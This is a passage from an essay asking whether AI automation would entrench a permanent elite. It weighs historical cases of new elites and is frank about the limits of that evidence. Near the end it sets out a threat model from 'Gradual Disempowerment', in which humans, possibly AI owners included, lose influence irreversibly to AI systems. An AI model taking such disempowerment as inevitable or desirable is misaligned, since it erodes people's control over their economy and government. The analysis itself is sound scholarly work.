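His prediction fits the early years of automation better than the later ones. Graduates could lose their careers long before machines can do the work of soldiers and police, and they would then have both a grievance and the means to act on it. Once machines could put down any revolt, a counter-elite would have far less chance of succeeding. Turnover could therefore come first and entrenchment later, and the permanent elite might be the revolutionaries or whoever else held power when revolts stopped working.

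### How far history is a guide

These conclusions rest on the seven cases in the table, which were all chosen because a new elite formed. A fairer test would include places where new wealth appeared and no small group captured it, such as Norway after it found oil. Leaving out such places makes new elites look more inevitable than they are.

Seven cases also provide very little evidence about probabilities. Of the six where anyone can judge closure, only Venice's was nearly complete. Even if the six were a random sample, which they aren't, the true rate of nearly complete closure could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 64%.

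The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. Venice's enrichment took over 300 years if counted from the reopening of the eastern sea lanes in the 960s, and about 215 if counted from the Byzantine trade privileges of 1082. The measures also differ. England's figures come from a land survey, Britain's from probate records, and Russia's largely from company ownership and magazine lists. Differences of a factor of three or more are probably real, but the gap between 17 years and 20 is too small to mean much. The cases aren't independent either, since Americans built their railways and steelworks with techniques that the British had spent decades developing.

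The most serious problem is that human work kept its value in every case. If AI removes that value, the resistance and bargaining that kept most of these elites open may not happen again. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could then lose influence over the economy, culture and government gradually and irreversibly, without anyone planning it. If the owners of AI lost their influence too, as Borretti expects, no human elite would be left to entrench itself.

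The nearest precedent for workers losing nearly all their value is what happened to horses. Turchin notes that the number of horses in the United States fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960, after engines took over their work. Unlike horses, people will have votes, savings and the ability to organise when automation arrives, but no historical case shows how long they could keep them afterwards.
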